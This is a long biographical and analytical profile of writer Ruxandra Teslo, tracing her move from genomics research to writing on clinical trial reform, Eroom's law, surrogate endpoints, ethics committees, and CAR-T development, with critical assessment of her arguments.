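# Ruxandra Teslo: From Genomics Research to Writing on Drug Development

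## Her scientific training and why she left research

Ruxandra Teslo is a writer and policy researcher who studies why new medicines are slow and expensive to develop. She trained in biochemistry and genomics. She is a fellow at Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that helps donors fund science, and a co-founder of Clinical Trial Abundance, a project to make trials in people more common, faster and more informative. She also writes a newsletter on Substack. Interviewers mostly ask her about trials. In *How to speed up clinical trials* (2026), from the magazine Works in Progress, for example, she explains why drug testing has become so costly and why companies now take their early trials to Australia.

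She publishes as Teslo, but her surname also appears as Tesloianu. The podcast Everybody Gets Pie introduced her as Ruxandra Tesloianu in *Biotech's Next Breakthrough?* (February 2026), and the web address of her UnHerd author page, *Ruxandra Teslo*, contains the longer form. Any scientific papers from her student years could be under either name.

### Oxford, Cambridge and venture capital

Teslo studied biochemistry at Oxford, then did a PhD in genomics at the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a research centre near Cambridge whose doctoral students receive their degrees from the University of Cambridge. Genomics is the study of an organism's whole DNA, whereas older genetics research often focused on one gene at a time. Genomics researchers read large amounts of DNA and use computers to find important differences, such as those between a tumour and the healthy tissue around it.

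The institute does this work on a large scale, and its students have written theses on the mutations that build up in human cancers, malaria parasites that resist a standard drug and the ancestry of Himalayan peoples. One student told the Sanger Institute's blog that the work alternated between the lab, where they grew cells and extracted DNA for sequencing, and the desk, where they analysed the data. Teslo's public profiles do not list her research subject, group or year of completion. The institute's list of theses includes none under either of her surnames, though it has few entries after 2020.

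Teslo told Patrick McKenzie, a writer on technology and finance who hosts the podcast Complex Systems, that she had completed her PhD very recently. He released the interview, *We should stop burning pharma trials' lab notes, with Ruxandra Teslo*, on 22 January 2026. The think tank Institute for Progress calls her "Dr." on its page *Ruxandra Teslo*, which lists work by her up to that month. UnHerd also credits her with the doctorate beside an article of 18 March 2026. The Roots of Progress Institute's profile, *Ruxandra Teslo*, still describes her as a PhD student, but it is undated and she evidently wrote it before she finished.

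That older profile, unlike the newer ones, mentions that Teslo interned as a biotech analyst during her studies, working for venture capital firms that invest in very young companies. She also wrote that reproductive technology interested her most, because she thought the field was neglected and saw it as a way to free women from the constraints of their biology. So she was already looking at how biology becomes a product while she was still a research student, though clinical trials had not yet become her subject.

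### How a drug gets from the laboratory to patients

Drug developers often picture their work as a funnel, with thousands of ideas and molecules going in and very few coming out as medicines. Early on, researchers test candidates on cells in a dish, small organised clusters of cells and animals. These models stand in for a human patient, but each has its own flaws, so researchers compare results across several before they trust any of them.

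A company that wants to go further in the United States must then deal with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may go into people and, later, whether anyone may sell it. The company shows the agency its laboratory and animal data to argue that a first human test is reasonably safe. Trials then usually run in three phases:

- Phase one gives the drug to a small number of people, often a few dozen, mainly to check its safety and find a tolerable dose.
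- Phase two continues to watch for harm in a larger group of patients and looks for early evidence that the drug works.
- Phase three compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in hundreds or thousands of patients, to produce the evidence of benefit on which approval normally rests.

The sequence of trial phases is more flexible than it looks. In *Clinic-in-the-Loop* (2026), an essay for the publisher Asimov Press, Teslo describes Kymriah, a treatment that re-engineers a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer. In 2017 the FDA approved it, without waiting for a phase three trial, for children and young adults with a leukaemia that had come back or had resisted treatment. The evidence came from a phase two trial in which 82 percent of the treated patients went into complete remission. With older treatments, only 10 to 20 percent of such patients had lived beyond five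 years.

This whole stage, called clinical development, consists of running the trials, manufacturing the drug for them and dealing with regulators. Teslo told Complex Systems that it accounts for about 70 percent of the cost of developing drugs, though she cited no study for the figure there. By her rough estimates, a phase three trial costs 100 to 500 million dollars and lasts three to seven years, sometimes longer, and clinical development takes perhaps seven to ten years in all.

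She and McKenzie put the price of one new drug at a billion dollars or more, with some estimates as high as two billion. That sum includes the failures, and most programmes fail. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

cost per approved drug = average cost of a programme ÷ share of programmes that succeed

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drug programme costs 100 million dollars on average and one in ten succeeds. Each approved drug then costs a billion dollars, including the cost of nine failures. A company could cut this to 500 million by doubling its success rate or halving its spending on each programme.

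Teslo works on the cost and length of clinical trials. When people hear that she wants to improve clinical development, she said, they tend to assume she means the success rate, and some ask whether she knows a biotech company working on that. She finds the question odd because every biotech company exists because its founders think they have found drugs more likely to succeed, and biomedical science as a whole has the same aim. In her view, far fewer people study what trials cost and how long they take.

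### Eroom's law

Eroom's law drew her to the subject. It is the observation that the cost of bringing a new drug to market, adjusted for inflation, has doubled about every nine years since the 1950s. Jack Scannell, a biotechnologist who has since written with Teslo, described it with colleagues in 2012. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, because drug development has worsened while computer chips have improved under Moore's law, the long-running trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years.

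A cost that doubles every nine years grows by only about 8 percent a year, but over 60 years it doubles about 6.7 times, which multiplies it by roughly 100. A drug that cost the equivalent of 10 million dollars at the start of that period would cost a billion at the end.

In her Asimov Press essay, Teslo writes that the trend has held since the 1950s. She was more careful in conversation with McKenzie, adding that it has levelled off over the last ten years or so. That qualification is substantial, because costs would have more than doubled in that decade at the old pace. Even so, the industry still pays about a hundred times what it once did for each new drug.

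The rise is puzzling because the science improved so much in the meantime. Most older drugs were small molecules, the simple chemicals found in pills. Developers can now also use antibodies, peptides (short protein chains, such as the new weight-loss drugs), gene therapies and engineered immune cells. McKenzie pointed out that computers and email ought to have made the work cheaper even without advances in biology.

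Teslo went through several explanations with him. One is that developers have already picked the easy targets. A new drug has to improve on the medicines patients can already get, and as those get better, the remaining room for improvement tends to shrink. Small improvements are expensive to prove, because a trial needs about four times as many patients to detect a difference half as large. This would push up costs even if every company and regulator worked perfectly, so it limits how much any reform could achieve.

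Scannell offers another explanation, a decline in what he calls predictive validity, or how well a result in a model forecasts the result in patients. If a cell or animal test predicts poorly, testing more molecules faster mostly sends more of the wrong ones into trials, where they fail at great expense. Teslo accepts that the models seem to have become less predictive over a long period, but she thinks they are now improving and reported that Scannell has noticed the same. That would fit with the plateau in costs, although she did not make the connection herself.

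She stresses the role of clinical development itself, which she thinks most discussions of the problem overlook. She had expected the high cost of trials to be unavoidable, since somebody has to recruit, treat and monitor patients and measure the results. The more she learned, the more of the cost looked to her like waste. McKenzie offered an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when he helped a university trial that was struggling to recruit patients online. Its sign-up form had 400 questions. The researchers needed four or five of the answers, but a graduate student had programmed the full set and nobody else on the team knew how to edit the page.

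Teslo recognised the pattern and traced it to how the industry divides its work. Because a programme takes so long, junior staff usually handle one part of it. They gain by getting a drug to the next stage, whether or not it eventually works, and few people see the whole process. Those who run individual trials become cautious because they have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. Companies also keep what they learn to themselves, so small inefficiencies build up that outsiders can't see.

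This is plausible, but the 70 percent figure gives it limited support because it shows only where the money goes today. Explaining a hundredfold rise would also require knowing how much the cost of trials has grown, and how much of that growth came from waste rather than from the larger trials needed to detect small improvements. The figure is more useful for estimating what reform could save. If clinical development makes up 70 percent of the total, halving its cost would cut the cost of developing a new drug by 35 percent. At the historical pace of Eroom's law, that would offset between five and six years of rising costs. This would be a large saving in an industry of this size, but most of the increase since the 1950s would remain.

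### From the bench to institutions

Teslo told Complex Systems that when she began her PhD, she expected to finish it, perhaps take a postdoc (a temporary research post after a doctorate) and perhaps become a professor. In the last year or two of the PhD, her attention turned to the drug industry's productivity, and she was surprised by how little her education had taught her about it. She had not heard of Eroom's law or predictive validity while studying biochemistry at Oxford or during her PhD, and nobody had discussed how the research around her was supposed to lead to a drug that worked.

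She objects to universities treating basic science as separate from clinical development, though she does not conclude that they should give it up. She argues that governments fund biomedical research so generously largely because they expect it to produce treatments, so it is strange that biologists rarely ask which kinds of research make trials more likely to succeed.

Then she tried to read up on clinical trials, and this seems to have settled her decision to leave research. In biology she was used to finding a review article on almost any topic. On trials, which take most of the money and much of the time in drug development, she found a few scattered papers and none of the dedicated institutes she had expected. Companies did the work and kept the details private. She came to see that the questions she cared about most were about institutions, rules and incentives, and that more lab experiments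 would not answer them.

Teslo also justified leaving by comparing what she might achieve in each career. As a genomics researcher, she could expect to publish papers that other genomics researchers would read and cite. A small improvement in clinical development would affect every drug that passed through it, and so perhaps millions of patients. But this comparison ignores the odds of success. A competent scientist can be fairly sure of publishing papers, while someone who tries to change how an industry and its regulators behave may well change nothing. Teslo did acknowledge that she was taking a personal risk by giving up an established career path for one with no job title or clear route to promotion, at an age when researchers have little security. She said universities reward people who stay within their own field, and it helped her that established figures were willing to vouch for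 her.

She had no experience running trials, so she read what was available and talked to people who worked on them. She found that being new to the field helped, because she could ask why an obviously inefficient step existed, and sometimes the only answer was that it had always been done that way. She was also clear that outsiders have to learn the field properly before proposing to change it. She began publishing what she found as she learned, much of it on her Substack.

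## The Substack and the readers who took it up

Before Teslo wrote about clinical trials, she wrote an essay criticising academic research on misinformation. She told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that it was her first, in *Ruxandra Teslo on What Elites Really Believe*, an episode of his podcast The Good Fight. In another essay, "How I Stopped Being a Culture Incel", she argued that scientists should care about culture because how much people value science depends on it.

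She was writing by September 2023, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, recommended her analysis of Vivek Ramaswamy's record in the drug industry. Ramaswamy was then running for the Republican presidential nomination. She wrote about medicine early on, alongside history and politics, and increasingly focused on it over the next two years. The essays on her Roots of Progress Institute profile include a practical guide to egg freezing, "The End of the Materialist Left?", and pieces on China's biotech industry and on manufacturing rules for cell and gene therapies.

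She called the newsletter Ruxandra's Substack. While a PhD student, she described it as "pro-progress, anti-safetyist commentary" on science and culture, and said she wanted to move culture towards optimism, abundance and freedom. The description appears in Reletter's newsletter directory entry, *Ruxandra's Substack*, which counted 44 issues at the time, and Asimov Press repeated it on a page of recommended newsletters. By March 2026, her UnHerd biography did not include that description and gave her subject as the intersection of science, culture and policy.

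Safetyism is a critics' word for putting safety above every competing good. Posts from the same period, such as "On how to test more drugs" and "I should have been braver", suggest that Teslo meant too much caution in medicine and in intellectual life. She still supported some precautions, and in 2025 she defended vaccinating every newborn against hepatitis B, a virus that attacks the liver. Some people on Twitter wanted doctors to test mothers instead and vaccinate only the babies of those who tested positive. Her answer, as Alexander summarised it in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For September 2025* (2025), was that tests take time and medical care is fragmented, so some positive results get lost, whereas a vaccine at birth is hard to get wrong. Infections in children have fallen by as much as two thirds in countries that switched to vaccinating everyone.

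### What elites believe

Teslo objected that misinformation experts claimed an authority nobody has. She told Mounk that finding out what is true is hard, and she compared the job title to setting up a truth ministry. As a genomics student, she could say this without hurting her career, but she thought many humanities scholars kept similar doubts to themselves.

But many claims are false beyond serious dispute, and a researcher can study how those spread without deciding the disputed ones. Teslo accepted that falsehoods will always circulate. She thought the loss of trust in institutions was the bigger problem, and that universities should regain that trust by correcting their own mistakes. One of her examples was a popular study that found Black newborns were more likely to die when a white doctor treated them. Mounk explained that white doctors were more likely to treat the babies with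 the most serious health problems, and that the difference disappeared once researchers accounted for this.

Mounk had found Teslo through her essay on luxury beliefs, an idea of the writer Rob Henderson. Henderson argues that elites once showed their status with expensive goods and now do it with opinions, such as "defund the police", whose consequences they don't have to face. Teslo agreed that many of these opinions are wrong, and that it's easier to hold a wrong opinion when other people face the consequences. But she disagreed about how status works. She argued that a status symbol has to be scarce, and anyone can say they want to defund the police, while few people can publish a much-cited paper or raise money for a start-up. She also saw no clear change from the past, since nineteenth-century novels are full of rich newcomers whom the upper classes reject for their manners and opinions.

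She also thought Henderson made elites sound too cynical. She considered most of them "lazily well-intentioned", meaning that they want to do good, feel good about wanting it, and don't check the results.

Mounk objected that opinions can still help people compete when they have roughly equal status. Graduate students, for example, don't yet have many achievements to show. Teslo thought this was a good point and added that someone who feels slightly inferior may use moral opinions to make a rival feel guilty. This weakens her argument from scarcity, which works better between social classes than within one. Neither of them offered data on whether elites signal with beliefs more than they used to, so that question remains open.

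### Weird Nerds and intellectual courage

In "The Weird Nerd comes with trade-offs" (2024), Teslo argued that universities drive out some of their most original people. Her main example was Katalin Karikó, the Hungarian-born biochemist who shared the 2023 Nobel Prize in medicine for work that made mRNA vaccines possible. Assistant Village Idiot's blog post *Weird Nerd Trade-Offs* (June 2024) quotes the opening, in which Karikó's mother used to call from Hungary around the Nobel announcements to ask whether her daughter would win. Karikó had no grants or tenure at that point, and the university later cleared out her office without warning her, but she kept working on mRNA for decades.

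In *The Weird Nerd comes with trade offs*, the blogger algiegray summarises the rest of the argument. Some people in academia had reacted badly when Karikó spoke about its politics, and Teslo took this as a sign of a wider problem. She contrasted the Weird Nerd, who cares intensely about ideas and is often awkward with people, with the "Successful Corporatist", who is able, sociable and well connected but less willing to take intellectual risks. Large collaborative projects, safer research, growing bureaucracy and the need to justify every choice to funders all favour the second type.

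Teslo wrote that an institution will soon turn against Weird Nerds unless it deliberately favours them. The trade-offs in her title are the drawbacks of keeping such people. Someone stubborn enough to spend decades on an unpopular idea may also be difficult to work with, and a university that selects for agreeable people will lose some of that stubbornness.

Karikó's story doesn't prove that universities choose badly, since we know it only because she turned out to be right. Other researchers have been just as stubborn about ideas that were wrong. To prove her case, Teslo would need to know how often Weird Nerds succeed when universities keep them, and how often more sociable scientists succeed with the same money. She would presumably answer that genius is so rare that a university has to put up with many failures to get one Karikó. That is a good reason to accept some failures, but it doesn't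 establish how many a university should accept.

A separate argument was over Teslo's original wording, which suggested that Weird Nerds were autistic, or at least that the two groups overlapped heavily. Many readers criticised this, and she changed the term in her writing but not her opinion, according to Assistant Village Idiot. The new wording makes the essay stronger, because her case against hiring for charm doesn't depend on a diagnosis. Many autistic people have no special gift for research, and many stubborn and original scientists are not autistic.

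Teslo most admired Karikó's intellectual courage, her willingness to hold to an idea through rejection and low status. She wrote a separate essay calling courage the scarcest resource. A couple of months later, in "I should have been braver", she said that noticing cowardice in other people had been only part of her reason for writing the first essay. As the title makes clear, she was also criticizing herself.

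When she started writing, Teslo could criticise misinformation research freely because the field had no power over her career. If scholars stay silent because they would lose their jobs for speaking, more secure jobs might help more than appeals to their courage. Teslo partly accepts this. She told Complex Systems that people who try something ambitious and fail should keep their colleagues' respect, and that senior people should encourage younger ones through the years when nobody can tell whether their work will succeed.

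### Progress studies, abundance and women

Many of Teslo's early readers came from two overlapping circles, progress studies and the abundance movement. Progress studies is a loose intellectual movement concerned with what causes scientific, technological and economic progress and how to speed it up. The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, proposed the name in 2019. The abundance movement is more political. Its supporters want to remove the rules and bottlenecks that keep useful things scarce.

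Alexander gave an example from housing in his September 2025 post. Some older people want quiet buildings without children, and families need somewhere to live. When homes are scarce, each group can get what it wants only if the other goes without. If homes were cheap enough, builders could provide both child-free buildings and homes for families.

Teslo shares this outlook. She told Mounk that people can afford to be kind to strangers partly because they no longer have to fight over food. Growing up in Romania also shaped her view, because she saw how hard it is to do science in a post-communist country. She thinks new drugs depend on markets in a way many critics of capitalism overlook. She took from the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey the idea that the Enlightenment owed much to a change in attitudes, as people began to talk about progress as a good thing.

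She is also interested in reproductive technology. She credits medical inventions such as the contraceptive pill with much of women's liberation, and expects newer ones to extend it. Egg freezing, for example, lets a woman store eggs while she is younger and try to use them later, though it can't guarantee a child.

The pill's effect depended on law as well as technology, however. American women could buy it from 1960, but in some states unmarried women had no legal right to contraception until a Supreme Court ruling in 1972. Similarly, if women delay having children because employers penalise mothers, egg freezing gives them more time but leaves the penalty in place. Teslo's argument still holds in a weaker form, since a legal right to the pill would have been worth little before anyone had invented it.

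Her main disagreement with the progress movement is about its audience. Men dominate the movement, she told Mounk, and tend to promote it in ways that appeal to other men, such as talk of conquering Mars. She thinks this is a serious mistake because women do so much to spread culture. She had already reviewed the theory that aristocratic women drove the early adoption of Christianity. Alexander linked to the review in September 2024 but wanted to read the sociologist Rodney Stark's book on the subject before forming an opinion.

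Teslo would rather the movement talked about medicine. Her example was cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. By her figures, average life expectancy for people with it rose from 4 to 44 years within a few decades. She suggested that women, whom she considers somewhat more prosocial than men on average, would find such progress more appealing than rockets.

She may be putting too much weight on presentation. People who dislike drug companies often object to their prices, and the leading cystic fibrosis drug has a US list price of more than 300,000 dollars a year. A moving story about the patients it helps does not answer that complaint. Making drugs cheaper to develop might, if companies passed on the savings, and Teslo's later work on trials at least aims to reduce that cost. That work also led her away from the simplest version of abundance politics. She had thought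 cutting regulation would be enough to fix drug development, but came to believe companies also need better access to what others have learned.

### How an unknown student found readers

Mounk told Teslo that neither he nor most other people had heard of her about a year before their interview. Her audience was still fairly modest when Reletter listed her newsletter at 116th in one of Substack's science charts, but its size probably mattered less than who was in it.

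Cowen, who also writes the popular economics blog Marginal Revolution, was among those who publicly supported her. She and McKenzie discussed how much a single tweet from Cowen can do for someone unknown, and McKenzie said Cowen had helped him too. McKenzie advised established people to treat such support like a portfolio of investments, because a recommendation takes almost no effort and, though most of the people they back may achieve little, a few will do very well.

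Alexander mentioned her in five of his link posts between September 2023 and October 2025, according to an index of the Astral Codex Ten archive. In January 2025 he linked to "The Case For Clinical Trial Abundance", which she wrote with Willy Chertman. Chertman is probably the "Will" that Reletter lists as the newsletter's second author. In September 2025 Alexander worried that Twitter ruins good people's thinking, but said Teslo was doing a great job there. He mentioned her replies to Curtis Yarvin, a writer hostile to democracy, about the history of Romania. In October he linked to her explanation of how trade secret law stops the FDA from publishing companies' filings.

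The Roots of Progress Institute, a non-profit that promotes the study of progress, also made her a fellow while she was a PhD student. Its fellowship trains people who write about progress and introduces them to editors and each other.

Teslo gave much of the credit to the work of writing. She told McKenzie that explaining a subject to a general audience forced her to understand it, and that readers pointed out things she had missed. Some of her most valuable contacts were strangers who had read an essay and written to her.

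She then reached a larger audience through other publications. She has written for Works in Progress and UnHerd, which published "Why society hates losers" on 18 March 2026. Her work for Asimov Press includes *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. In January 2026 the Institute for Progress published her articles on ethics committees and on the measurements used in drug trials. That month she told McKenzie that she had recently written for the New York Times.

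## Her work on reforming clinical trials

### How Clinical Trial Abundance began

Clinical Trial Abundance began as a project of the Institute for Progress, with support from Renaissance Philanthropy. On 7 October 2024, regulators, academics, people from the drug industry, and researchers who run trials met at a workshop in Washington to discuss policy proposals. The Institute for Progress (2024) published the proposals that December as "The Case for Clinical Trial Abundance".

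Teslo was still a PhD student when she wrote the introduction with Willy Chertman, a doctor who was then a biotechnology fellow at the institute. The newsletter Slow Boring published it as *The case for clinical trial abundance* (Chertman and Tesloianu, 2024). Teslo did not write any of the nine policy memos that followed, though Chertman wrote one.

She has since written that she launched the project. Her biographies call her a co-founder, as did UnHerd in March 2026, when it also listed her as a fellow at Renaissance Philanthropy. In July 2026 the Institute for Progress said that she helps lead it. "Co-founder" fits the early record best, because she was involved in the first publication but shared the work with Chertman, the memo writers and two organisations. The name has also spread beyond the original project. Adam Kroetsch, a former FDA employee who writes about trials, describes an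 "informal coalition" in *Policy and Practice*.

Chertman and Teslo opened with dapagliflozin, a diabetes drug that the FDA approved in 2014. Doctors already had safety data on it, but approval took another six years for heart failure and seven for kidney disease. Their model of a better trial was RECOVERY, a British study of COVID-19 treatments. Its organisers asked a few important questions and made it easy for hospitals to enrol patients. By Chertman and Teslo's figures, the trial cost about an eightieth as much as a traditional one and probably saved hundreds of thousands of lives by showing that steroids worked.

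Several memos aimed to make more trials like that possible. Martin Landray, who co-led RECOVERY, wanted short consent forms that patients could understand. Michael Lingzhi Li wanted companies to check less trial data against hospital records and concentrate on the errors that matter most. The FDA had signalled in 2013 that it would accept this kind of monitoring, but the old practice remained common. That supports Teslo's later view that removing a rule is often not enough.

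In Fight Aging!'s *The Clinical Trial Abundance Proposals Seem Too Little*, a blogger on longevity research argued that the project was too timid and that its proposals would make no difference even if governments adopted them. He wanted a separate system of drug development, built on medical tourism and outside the FDA's control. But RECOVERY achieved its savings within an ordinary public health service and regulatory system, so large improvements don't always require a separate system.

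### What researchers learn from trials

In "To Get More Effective Drugs, We Need More Human Trials" (2025), Teslo and Jack Scannell made the scientific case that the drug industry can't escape Eroom's law unless trials become more efficient and more informative. The reading list *Why clinical trials are broken & how to fix them* recommends the piece as a short introduction.

Critics replied that making trials cheaper would treat biotechnology like a casino, with companies betting on more drugs and exposing more patients to harmful ones. They said companies should look for better drugs instead. Teslo answered in "Clinic-in-the-Loop" that trials are one of the ways researchers find better drugs.

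Her example is CAR-T, the type of treatment that includes Kymriah. It gives a patient's T cells, a kind of immune cell, a receptor that recognises a protein on the cancer. The first versions, which entered human testing in the mid-2000s, killed cancer cells effectively in the laboratory but brought patients little lasting benefit. Small trials, usually with fewer than ten patients, helped researchers find out why. The researchers counted the engineered cells in patients' blood and saw that the cells arrived and recognised the cancer, but that their numbers soon fell. Immunologists already knew that T cells need a second signal to keep working, and the first receptors supplied only one.

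Researchers therefore added a second signal. In 2011 Carl June's group at the University of Pennsylvania reported on a leukaemia patient who had received less than a hundredth of the dose used in one trial of the older design. The cells multiplied more than a thousandfold and lasted for months, which surprised even their designers. Kymriah grew out of this work. In the trial that led to its approval, about 55 to 60 percent of patients were alive after five years.

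This argument is separate from the one about cost. In the earlier hypothetical example, halving the cost of a programme cut the cost per approved drug to 500 million dollars, even if companies learned nothing from their failures. If what they learned also raised the success rate from 10 to 15 percent, the cost per approved drug would fall to about 333 million. Teslo expects both effects, but a reform could easily make programmes cheaper without raising the success rate.

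CAR-T is a good example, but it's a single success chosen with hindsight. According to *A conversation with Jack Scannell*, the industry's clinical success rate stayed flat for fifty years, even though companies ran many trials. They may also have been moving on to harder diseases, or have learned too little because they measured too little and didn't share their results. A paper by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues offers Teslo stronger support. They point out that a laboratory model's predictive validity is hard to measure until drugs succeed or fail, so researchers would learn sooner from faster trials which models to trust.

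A guest columnist in Clinical Leader (2026) would instead require companies to show evidence that a drug works before testing it in people, because every failure uses money and patients that could have gone to a better drug. The early CAR-T cells are a difficult case for this view because they failed despite excellent laboratory results.

The bigger difficulty for Teslo is that cheap trials are often not the informative ones. RECOVERY was cheap partly because its organisers measured little, whereas the CAR-T researchers learned so much because they measured a great deal in a few people. A reader who raised this trade-off in the comments at Asimov Press admitted they didn't know where the best balance lay. Teslo thinks small studies run by academic doctors produce the most discoveries, but shorter consent forms and lighter monitoring would probably save the most money in large trials.

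### Surrogate endpoints

When a disease progresses slowly, researchers may have to wait years before enough patients get worse or die to show whether a drug works. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that regulators accept in place of the outcome patients care about. For example, they may accept a drop in blood pressure in place of a drop in strokes.

Teslo began a series on the subject in December 2025 with *Proxy Praxis*, published by the Institute for Progress. She argues that good surrogate endpoints change which diseases companies study as well as how long they wait. She cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found private companies invested 112 percent more in blood cancers, where the FDA nearly always accepted surrogates, than in solid tumours, where it accepted them about half the time. The researchers estimated that getting a drug to market a year sooner raised investment by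 7 to 23 percent.

Knowing which measurements to trust is difficult. People with denser bones tend to have fewer fractures, but a drug that increases bone density won't necessarily prevent them. In a major trial, fluoride increased bone density but didn't reduce fractures, because it also made the bone more brittle.

Researchers try to rule this out by comparing many randomised trials. For each trial, they calculate how much the drug changed the surrogate and the real outcome. They then check how closely the two effects match across trials, often using R², a statistic that runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one.

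In the Institute for Progress' second *Proxy Praxis* paper, Teslo describes how a group of academics called SABRE needed 12 years to get bone density through the FDA's formal process for approving surrogates. This should have been an easy case, because doctors had used bone density since the 1980s and nearly every osteoporosis trial had already measured it.

The academics started in 2013 and spent about five years gathering and analysing data on more than 150,000 people from 50 trials. Companies were mostly willing to share, but the lawyers had to agree terms, and some datasets had changed hands when companies merged. The academics did this alongside their normal jobs, with about $2 million in total, some of it from the National Dairy Council. By 2018 they had found that at least one measure of bone density passed an R² of 0.65, a common standard for a strong surrogate, for both spinal and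 other fractures. The FDA's process then took another seven years.

Teslo estimates that the change could transform osteoporosis trials:

| | Trial that counts fractures | Trial that measures bone density |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000–16,000 | 500–1,000 |
| Length | 3–5 years or more | Under 18 months |
| Cost | 500 million dollars or more | Under 100 million dollars |

Her estimate of the trials' length was a little optimistic. According to epocrates' *FDA qualifies hip bone density as surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis drug trials* (2026), the FDA accepted the change in hip density at 24 months as a surrogate endpoint, so companies will have to follow each patient for at least two years.

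She blames the long delay on scattered data, slow regulators and a lack of money. Once the FDA accepts a surrogate, every company can use it, so none has much reason to pay for the research. She wants governments and other funders to treat that research as a shared investment, and the FDA to make its process faster and clearer. The first two papers mostly explain the problem and leave detailed reforms for later in the series.

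Work on myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, suggests that SABRE's experience was not a one-off. Researchers wanted to judge treatments in trials by testing for the few cancer cells left afterwards. This could cut the wait for results from more than a decade to about a year, according to Healio's *FDA panel backs residual disease as reasonable surrogate endpoint in myeloma trials* (2024). The FDA's advisers voted 12 to 0 for the idea, but only after 15 years of work, according to the University of Miami's *Significant Published Analysis Supports New "MRD" Endpoint for Multiple Myeloma*.

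The main objection to surrogates is that a bad one can get a useless drug approved. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Earlier trials had shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow patients' decline. Three of the FDA's advisers resigned, and the drug's maker later withdrew it. Its list price had been $56,000 a year. A surrogate that works in one disease can also fail in another. The time before a cancer grows again predicts survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer.

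Teslo accepts all this and wants the FDA to test old surrogates as strictly as new ones. She cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer. Researchers had published no analysis across trials for 22 of them, and only three of the rest showed consistently strong results. She thinks the FDA holds new surrogates to a very high standard but keeps accepting weak old ones out of habit.

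This is a good answer to the problem of useless drugs, but small trials are worse at finding rare harms. Teslo cites odanacatib, an osteoporosis drug that Merck tested in more than 16,000 women, to show how expensive fracture trials are. The drug worked, but Merck abandoned it because an analysis found a higher risk of stroke. If 500 people in a trial take a drug that seriously harms one in a thousand, the trial will more likely than not miss the harm. Companies could follow patients after approval to catch such harms, but Teslo notes that critics say they often don't do this properly.

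### Letting researchers choose their ethics committee

Before researchers in the United States can test a drug on people, an ethics committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve the study. The country has about 2,300 of these boards, according to Undark (2024). Most belong to universities, but independent companies run some of the largest.

In "Protect Human Subjects, Not Bureaucracy" (January 2026), written for the Institute for Progress, Teslo argues that university boards have become too concerned with paperwork. She traces this to the years around 2000, when the government suspended or restricted research at eight major hospitals and universities after several scandals, including the death of Jesse Gelsinger in a gene therapy trial. Inspectors looked closely at whether boards had documented every step, so universities hired compliance staff to make sure they had.

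Drug companies can take their trials to an independent review board, but universities usually require their researchers to use the in-house one. Teslo describes a rare-disease study that used only stored samples and waited two and a half years for approval. The researchers had to work through a university employee who took six months to produce a first draft. An independent board later told Teslo's team that it would probably have reviewed the study in about seven days for $1,105.

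She proposes two changes:

- Universities that receive federal research money would have to let researchers choose any qualified board, and could not repeat its ethical review. They could still refuse a study for practical reasons, such as a lack of equipment.
- Universities would have to stop paying for their boards out of general overheads. Researchers would put the cost in their grant budgets, where they could compare prices.

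Teslo expects competition to make institutional review boards faster and more consistent. Federal rules already allow outside review, and since 2018 the National Institutes of Health has required a single board for the multi-site studies it funds. In one flu vaccine trial, hospitals that used an outside board got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days at the others.

The evidence for a large effect on drug trials is thin. The study of stored samples was not a trial, and trials of treatments always need a full board meeting. Teslo's main comparison of review times is between one independent board and a single veterans' hospital from 2009 to 2011. The vaccine trial shows that one board can replace many, but it doesn't show that competition makes boards faster. Forty days is also a small part of a phase three trial that lasts several years, though it may matter more to an academic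 running a small study on a short grant.

One objection is that researchers would shop around for the most lenient board, and that boards would lower their standards to attract them. This concern has some basis, since in 2009 investigators working for Congress sent a fake study of a surgical gel to three independent boards and one approved it.

Teslo replies that independent boards follow the same federal rules and could lose their business if they failed an audit. She suggests adding spot checks and limiting the choice to accredited boards. She also points out that university boards have conflicts of interest of their own. In the Gelsinger case, the lead researcher and the university had financial ties to the company that stood to benefit from the trial.

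Her reply shows that university boards aren't obviously safer, but her own history of the system suggests that audits are weak protection. If inspectors mostly check paperwork, a lenient board with perfect records will pass. A better test would be to send the same difficult proposals to many boards and compare which risks they notice. Officials could do this before letting researchers choose freely among them.

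### Australia and China

Teslo often cites other countries to show that early trials can be quicker and cheaper. In Australia, a company usually needs an ethics committee's approval and then only has to notify the national regulator. Australia's manufacturing rules for small trials are also more flexible than those in the United States. American researchers testing cell therapies often have to use facilities that meet full commercial standards, which can cost millions of dollars even for a handful of patients.

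However, part of Australia's advantage comes from its taxpayers, because the government refunds up to 43.5 percent of small companies' eligible research spending. The United States could copy Australia's manufacturing rules and still be a more expensive place to run trials.

China is Teslo's main example of what happens when a country tests ideas quickly. In *The blood cancer that became solvable* (Works in Progress, 2026), she and Amol Punjabi compare two CAR-T treatments for myeloma. American researchers developed Abecma, while Legend Biotech, a Chinese company, developed Carvykti using small antibodies of a type found in llamas. Legend treated its first trial patient in 2016 and presented results a year later. By the end of 2017, the American company Johnson & Johnson had agreed to pay $350 million upfront to share the drug.

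Carvykti's results were better at every stage. Every patient in the first Chinese trial responded, compared with about 80 percent in the American one. In later trials, 76 percent of Carvykti patients were alive after a year and their cancer had not worsened, compared with 55 percent of Abecma patients. After five years, a third of the Carvykti patients were still free of the disease, although most had already tried several other treatments.

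Teslo and Punjabi credit China's system of small, doctor-led trials with letting companies test drugs sooner. They write that such a trial can start about six months after a company designs a promising drug, while in the United States it can take 18 months or more.

The story is weaker support for Teslo and Punjabi's point about speed than it first appears. The figures come from separate trials whose patients may have differed, and Abecma reached the American market a year earlier. Carvykti seems to have won because its design was better. Teslo's summary for the Works in Progress newsletter credits the engineering as well as the speed. She and Punjabi also don't describe Legend fixing a failed early version after a trial, as researchers had done with the first CAR-T cells. A fast system lets companies try more designs, but one successful drug can't show how much that helped.

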